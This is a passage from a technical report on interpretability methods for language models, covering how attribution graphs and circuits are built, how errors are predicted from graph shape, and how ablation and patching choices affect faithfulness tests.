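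Their method, s-Trace, scores an edge by the length of its vector as a share of the total length of all vectors entering the same node. It starts from the final vector at the last position and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the subgraph, until it has s edges. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compare the output probabilities with the full model's:

error = ½ Σ |P(v) − P′(v)|, summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

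If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the subgraph gives each 0.5, the error is 0.2.

The error fell in two phases as the subgraph grew. Between 0.01% and 1% of the edges, each addition reduced the error substantially. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the probability. Beyond that, the subgraph had to grow about tenfold to capture much more. The first phase added mainly early layers, and the second added later layers and more attention edges. Attention edges made up only about half of the 0.1% subgraph, though they make up over 99% of the edges in the full graph.

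On a 100-token prompt, 0.1% of the edges is still about 5,000, far too many to read. A better score might find a smaller subgraph, since a long vector may have little effect on the answer. Kervadec and colleagues did beat a random baseline that always kept the residual stream and favoured MLPs.

Parts of the pattern may come from the scoring. The smallest subgraphs consist almost entirely of final layers, as expected when the search starts there. Stream vectors also tend to grow with depth, so an update of a given length makes up a larger share of an early vector than of a late one. This could favour early layers in the core.

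Uncertain predictions tended to need larger subgraphs, but the correlation between subgraph size and the entropy of the output, a standard measure of uncertainty, averaged only 0.22. Rare words also needed more edges than common ones. Subgraph size therefore reflects more than uncertainty, though these weak correlations don't establish what else it measures.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

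Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether right and wrong reasoning steps have graphs of different shapes. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and made an attribution graph for every step of its written solutions. The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic, and school maths questions from GSM8K. A program checked the steps in the first two, and a larger language model judged those in GSM8K.

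From each pruned graph, they calculated the number of active features, their spread across layers, their average influence, the edge density and other properties. They then trained a standard classifier to predict errors from these numbers. The table compares this classifier with the best of ten baselines, which is not always the same one. AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that a wrong step gets a higher error score than a right one, so guessing would give 50. False alarms are the share of right steps flagged when the method catches 95% of the wrong ones.

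| Problems | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, graphs | False alarms, best baseline | False alarms, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8 | 75.9 | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 63.3% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 86.3% | 79.6% |

The graphs did best in every comparison, but only the arithmetic results look strong. In the Boolean data, 0.2% of steps were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. To catch 19 of those 20, the classifier would also have to flag about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

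It is less clear that the edges helped. The classifier's inputs include the probability and entropy of the output, which some baselines use on their own. They also include counts of active features by layer, which require transcoders but no graph. Most baselines were single scores, and the two trained ones were given only the average of the model's internal vectors. A fairer comparison would train the same classifier on all the inputs except the edges.

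The signs of error also differed between types of problem, so a classifier trained on one type may not work on another. Still, Zhao and colleagues corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features their analysis had identified. This suggests that some of these features contribute to the errors, regardless of how much the edges add.

Guo, Lin and colleagues studied systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026). These systems often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. Guo and colleagues made graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. They added up the edges between features to get edges between token positions.

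Graphs for right answers had longer paths, more edges per node and less concentration on a single node, and they used the middle layers more. The same held for Qwen3 8B. But path length and density also depend on the number of tokens, so a difference in token count between right and wrong answers could explain some of this. The paper also defines one measure as the share of cases where two nodes feed into a third, but later interprets it as one node feeding several.

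A neural network trained on the graphs detected wrong answers with an accuracy 11.53% higher, on average, than the only baseline, which was asking Llama whether its own answer was correct. This comparison doesn't show that the graphs contain more information about wrong answers than a probe could find in the model's activations, or even more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens provide.

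The graphs also suggested that in wrong answers, the model relied on the documents before it had processed the question properly. Guo and colleagues therefore increased attention within the question by 50% and halved attention to the documents in the early layers, then strengthened the flow from the question to the answer in later layers. On 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more right answers. The gain may not hold up on other questions, because the researchers had used the same set to find the problem. They also compared the change only with no change, so reweighting attention in some other way might have helped too.

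### Structure that comes from the method

Some patterns appear in every attribution graph because of how researchers make it. Edges run from earlier layers to later ones in any transformer, including an untrained one. Transcoder training and pruning make the graphs sparse, and the number of steps depends on the type of transcoder, as it did for the Copenhagen prompt. The "Texas" step in the Dallas graph is a finding because replacing it changed the answer predictably, not simply because it appears in the graph.

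Lindsey and colleagues noticed that pruned graphs often have nodes in all layers at the last token position, but only in early layers at earlier positions. They suggest that the model fetches information from earlier words and then does most of its computation at the last position. This is plausible, but part of the pattern is unavoidable. A feature at an earlier position can't affect the output if it writes only after the last attention layer, because no later head can move its vector to the last position. Pruning may also remove features that mainly affect where heads attend, because the graph has no edges for that effect.

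The "6 + 9" feature has a partly mathematical explanation. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be a number f(a) for the first plus a number g(b) for the second, so

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the feature's threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must exceed it too, although neither equals 5. A general sum feature therefore needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this follows from the architecture of both the transcoder and the model. Some intermediate features had to appear, but it was an empirical finding that they matched pairs of last digits.

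Structure found with different methods is more likely to belong to the model. Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that are active just before a likely word and lower its score, including one for "Austin". The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small do much the same for names, and researchers found them by patching whole attention heads, without a transcoder.

The method can also miss structure. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for planning in rhymes, code and cooking. Rhyme sounds had their own transcoder features, probably because poems are common in training data, but code and cooking had no comparable groups of features. The models may still plan programs or recipes, but this way of finding plans doesn't work without such features.

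## How far the graph matches the model

A small, well-labelled graph can still misrepresent the model. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, whose features may not work the way the original MLPs do. A component graph comes from tests on the original model, but its edges depend on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. Researchers check both kinds of graph by changing something inside the model and comparing the effect with what they expected, and their choice of method matters a good deal.

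### The right output from the wrong mechanism

Suppose an MLP has two neurons. One responds to French text and adds (1, 0) to the residual stream, and the other responds to medical text and adds (0, 1). In the training data, French and medical text always occur together, so the MLP adds either (1, 1) or nothing.

A transcoder with decoder vectors of length 1 could copy the two neurons as two features, each with an activation of 1. It could also use a single "French medical text" feature that points in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and has an activation of 1.41. Both versions reproduce the output exactly. Training penalises the total activation, which is 2 in the first version and 1.41 in the second, so it favours the single feature.

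The two differ only when someone removes the French part of the input. The original MLP then writes (0, 1), while the single feature loses half its activation and writes (0.5, 0.5). A graph with this feature would suggest that French text contributes to both outputs, when it contributes to only one.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLP and fail on other text. It might also take a shortcut, such as a linear approximation that is usually correct. They hope to reduce the problem by using varied training data and by training the transcoder to match every layer's output, not just the model's final answer. Neither step guarantees that the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the MLP, so they test the graphs afterwards.

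### Constrained patching

Their main test is an intervention called constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. Choose a feature, a new activation for it, and a range of layers, such as layers 1 to 5.
3. At each layer in the range, add the change in what the feature writes there to the stored MLP output.
4. Run the model again with these altered MLP outputs fixed inside the range. Let the MLPs after the range recompute their outputs as usual.
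5. Compare the later features and the output probabilities with those of the first run.

Changing what the feature writes at each layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a cross-layer feature writes 1 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and the original MLP in layer 3 writes its 1 only because it reads the 1 from layer 2. If researchers subtract 1 at layer 2, the layer 3 MLP already stops writing its 1. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 brings the total change to −3 when it should be −2. Constrained patching avoids this because the layer 3 MLP's output can't change in response to the subtraction at layer 2.

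However, the test also blocks real effects inside the range. A change in layers 1 to 5 can alter a feature in layer 3, but the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 then overwrite some or all of the effects that should follow. In the acronym graph for "DAG", the features that combine the letters are in layer 13 and above. Changing the "Analytics" features over a range that covers those layers prevents the combining features from responding, so the measured effect on the answer should shrink.

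An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after every change. It includes these further effects, but it encodes and decodes the features repeatedly, and each round can add error. It is also less useful for checking a single edge.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed in these tests, so the tests can't show whether a change would have made a head attend to different positions.

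### Why direct edges almost always pass

The basketball graph from the start of this report shows which results of such a test are informative. The Michael Jordan node, M, contributes 1.5 to the basketball node, B, and 0.5 directly to the logit, L. B contributes 3 to L. If researchers set M to zero, they would expect L to fall by 3.5.

Most of the agreement on the direct edges is expected, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced them. It removes M's vector from the stream, and B's input is a dot product with the stream, so B's input falls by 1.5. The direct fall of 0.5 in L follows in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are almost certain to pass when the attention weights are fixed, and certain to pass when the range ends at the layer where the target feature reads the stream.

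The other 3 is the real test because it depends on whether the original MLP, now reading a changed stream, stops writing what B represents. If the MLP doesn't behave like B, L may fall by only 0.5. A chain therefore passes the test only if the expected change appears at least two steps after the intervention.

### The measurements

Ameisen and colleagues tested the connections between features on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in each graph in turn, from the layer where it reads to two layers later, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph averaged 0.72. Few pairs had a large calculated influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

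This is good evidence that the graph ranks the connections roughly correctly. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effects, and no evidence of their direction, because the researchers compared absolute values. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges that were almost certain to agree.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects at every later layer. They changed an earlier feature, or added a random vector or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. They measured each effect by subtracting the activations of the same model's unchanged run. The two models have identical activations when nothing is changed, so any difference between the effects is a failure of the replacement model.

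One layer after the change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between their directions, so the models already differed noticeably. The normalised squared error was about 0.4.

The errors then compounded, with the directions of the effects diverging gradually and their sizes enormously. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reproduced the MLP outputs better on ordinary text. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest ones.

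Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation explains much of the difference in size. Suppose a change doubles the length of a stream vector. The original model divides the vector by its new length, so the next layer's input stays its usual size. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, so the next layer's input is twice as long. An error like this can grow at every layer.

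The error nodes probably add to the problem. An intervention changes the features but leaves the errors fixed, even though the part of the original MLP's output that they represent may change completely.

The case studies used easier tests, which helps explain why many of their interventions succeeded despite these results. Ameisen and colleagues point out the apparent conflict. They usually changed a whole supernode at once, checked only whether other supernodes and outputs went up or down, and tried several ranges of layers and chose the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test even if it gives poor estimates of individual effects. They write that a graph would ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

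### Pushing features past zero

In many experiments, switching a feature off wasn't enough to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation. When they added a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally is.

They think this is because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes the features' roles correctly. Suppose the model adds 6 to the logit of "Austin" and the features in a supernode account for 3 of it. Setting the features to zero leaves the other 3, which may be enough for the model to give the same answer. Setting them to −1 times their original activation subtracts another 3 and brings the total to zero. The missing part may come from similar features outside the supernode, from error nodes, or from effects that constrained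 patching blocked.

The strength needed for a clear effect also depended on the supernode. In the "DAG" graph, the supernode for saying "A" in second place contains one feature, while the one for saying "D" in first place contains six. Reversing the single feature had only a minor effect on the answer, partly because it acts through the features for "DA". Setting it to −5 times its original activation had a clear effect.

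This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the experiments less conclusive. An intervention several times stronger than anything in normal use can show that a feature is able to change the answer, but not how much it contributed on the original prompt. Results from different supernodes are also hard to compare if each needed a different intervention strength.

### Features that were switched off

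Interventions can test the nodes in an attribution graph, but features that something suppressed never appear as nodes.

A "can't answer" feature might have a threshold of 2 and receive 4 in any conversation from features that are active by default. On the Michael Jordan prompt, "known answer" features contribute −3, so its total input is 1 and it stays inactive. The graph therefore omits both its node and the −3 edge into it. A reader would see the "known answer" features but not that they kept the "can't answer" feature inactive.

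A large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features, too many to add to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues instead recommend comparing contrastive pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about Michael Batkin, and looking for features that are active on only one. These can then go into the graph as extra nodes.

The edges of inactive features are easy to calculate because a feature has an input even when that input is too low to activate it. For this reason, Mazur and colleagues explain the inputs of features in an image model, and their calculation also works for inactive features.

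The method works only if the researcher chooses the right contrast. Comparing a famous name with an unknown one reveals features for familiarity, but not features that both names suppress. The method also loses one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, that a researcher can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that would switch off the active features one at a time and record which inactive features become active.

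### Graphs full of error nodes

Other parts of the computation are missing because the transcoder didn't reproduce them. On ordinary text, the error nodes may be scattered through the graph and leave the main paths visible. On unusual text, they can dominate the graph, as they did for the scrambled request for password-stealing software, probably because the transcoder's training data included little text of this kind.

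A low completeness score indicates that error nodes supply much of the input, but the score can't show whether the missing part was decisive. A graph may account for 90% of the inputs and still lack the step a reader wants to understand.

Ameisen and colleagues list several possible remedies. Larger transcoders trained on more data would leave smaller errors, and a more flexible design might too. Training on the kind of text under study could help with unusual prompts. Training the whole replacement model together might reduce the errors that matter most for the answer, even if the average error stayed the same. Researchers could also trace the inputs of an error node so that the path no longer ends there, though the node would remain unexplained.

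### What researchers put in place of a removed part

Component graphs have no transcoder errors, because researchers test the original attention heads and MLPs. But the result depends on how they remove, or ablate, a component.

Suppose a head writes a number that raises the correct answer's logit by the same amount. On half of the prompts for a task it writes 6, and on the other half it writes 4. On a prompt where it writes 6, researchers could replace its output in several ways:

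| Replacement | New value | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| The mean over all prompts | 5 | 1 |
| The value from a prompt of the other kind | 4 | 2 |

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Only the first tests whether the model depends on the head at all, so the head could be essential in one graph and absent from another.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices researchers make when testing a circuit. Researchers choose which replacement value to use, how finely to divide the model, and whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths. They also choose whether to treat token positions separately, whether to destroy a working signal or restore a damaged one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier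 studies, no two of which had made the same choices.

The last two choices give four different tests of a circuit:

| Prompt | What researchers change | What should happen if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Put corrupted values into the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Put clean values into the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Put corrupted values everywhere else | The behaviour stays |
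| Corrupted | Put clean values everywhere else | The behaviour doesn't return |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit can produce the behaviour, but the second is less strict. It puts clean values into the circuit's heads, and the information can then travel from those heads along any edge, including edges outside the circuit. The third test corrupts everything else, so the information can travel only along the circuit's edges.

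The best-known circuit, which finds the right name in "Mary and John" prompts, has a similar problem. Its diagram shows specific edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their means. The 26 heads inside could still send each other information along connections the diagram doesn't show, so the test could succeed even if the arrows were incomplete. According to a forum summary of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, this circuit and one for Python documentation were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely.

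Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't have one correct circuit, because the type of ablation helps to define the task. This also weakens tests that score an automatic method by how well it recovers a hand-drawn circuit, because a method that uses a different ablation may find a different circuit that is correct for that ablation.

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* proposes a less arbitrary replacement value for each component, the constant that reduces the model's performance least on average. If the model still performs badly, a poor choice of constant can't be the reason. But researchers still have to make the other five choices.

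### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Small changes to the prompts or settings of edge attribution patching, which averages estimated scores over a set of prompts, can also produce very different circuits. In GPT-2 small, researchers get many different circuits for the task of continuing a year with a larger number when they vary how they resample the prompts, combine the scores, replace values, estimate effects and prune edges. No choice of settings makes the circuits consistently more stable.

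The edges in a circuit can change with the sample of prompts, and one likely reason is the cut-off. If a circuit keeps the 200 highest-scoring of 32,491 edges, many edges just above and below the cut-off will have almost the same score, and changing a few prompts can change which ones are kept. A standard measure of the overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 100 have an index of 100/300, or 0.33. A single search doesn't show which edges depend on the choice of prompts, but researchers can repeat the search on different samples and report how often each edge appears.

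Stability wouldn't settle the matter, because a model can contain more than one circuit that produces the same behaviour. Take a small network that has to output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has three internal units:

h1 = max(a − b, 0), h2 = max(b − a, 0), h3 = max(a + b − 1, 0).

The network's output is 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 + 0.5a + 0.5b − h3, and it answers 1 if the output is above 0.25. One possible circuit contains only h1 and h2, which check whether the inputs differ. Another contains only h3 and the direct connections from a and b. The direct connections add the inputs, and h3 cancels the sum when both are 1.

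| a, b | Full network | h1 and h2 only | a, b and h3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits give the right answer for every input when the rest of the network is set to zero. They share no internal units and suggest different explanations. Someone who stops searching at the first small circuit that works will report one of them as the mechanism, although the network uses both. Removing either circuit alone reveals the problem, because the network still answers correctly. A good test therefore checks whether the circuit works alone and whether the behaviour disappears without it.

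*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same difficulty for single causes. If either of two heads is enough to produce an effect, removing one changes nothing, and a method that tests them separately can miss both. The backup name movers make this mistake more likely in the "Mary and John" circuit.

The paper also warns that in a neural network, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Suppose A raises B from 3 to 5, and C is active whenever B is above 2. Removing B switches C off, but removing A only lowers B to 3, so C stays active. A graph assembled from tests of single edges would have a path from A through B to C, even though A made no difference to C on this prompt. Researchers therefore need to test the whole path as well as its edges.

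### Using graphs to find hypotheses

Given these limits, Ameisen and colleagues mainly use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses. A typical hypothesis covers a small part of a graph, such as one feature activating another, which then makes a particular word more likely. The researchers test the hypothesis in the original model and don't assume that the rest of the graph is correct.

Not every study takes the second step. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports interventions on a model whose MLPs had been replaced by transcoders, with the changes in the output judged by eye. A successful result supports the graph as a description of the replacement model, but the original model might respond differently.

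A researcher might have found the same features by simpler means, so even a successful test in the original model doesn't show that the graph was useful. Mazur and colleagues compared the two approaches for FLUX, the image generator. They replaced only the MLP containing the changed feature with a transcoder and left the rest of the model unchanged, including the later layers that their graphs don't cover. In ten experiments, people compared images made with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which, and answered a multiple-choice question. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, who agreed fairly well.

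One experiment concerned colour priors, the model's tendency to give objects their usual colours. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected this tendency more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. The graph therefore provided information that a list of active features didn't. The researchers had built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This reduces the risk of reporting only the successes, but it doesn't show how often a graph leads to a useful hypothesis.

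Anthropic published a similar test on its Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026. Two features looked alike from their output tokens, since both seemed to promote the word "green", but they connected to different later features. One led mainly to features for green as a hexadecimal colour code, and the other to features for naming colours in several languages. The researchers therefore predicted that the first feature would matter for the question "What is the hex value of green?". When they pushed it below zero, the answer changed from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. This was a harder test than explaining an answer they had already seen, because they used the connections to choose a new prompt.
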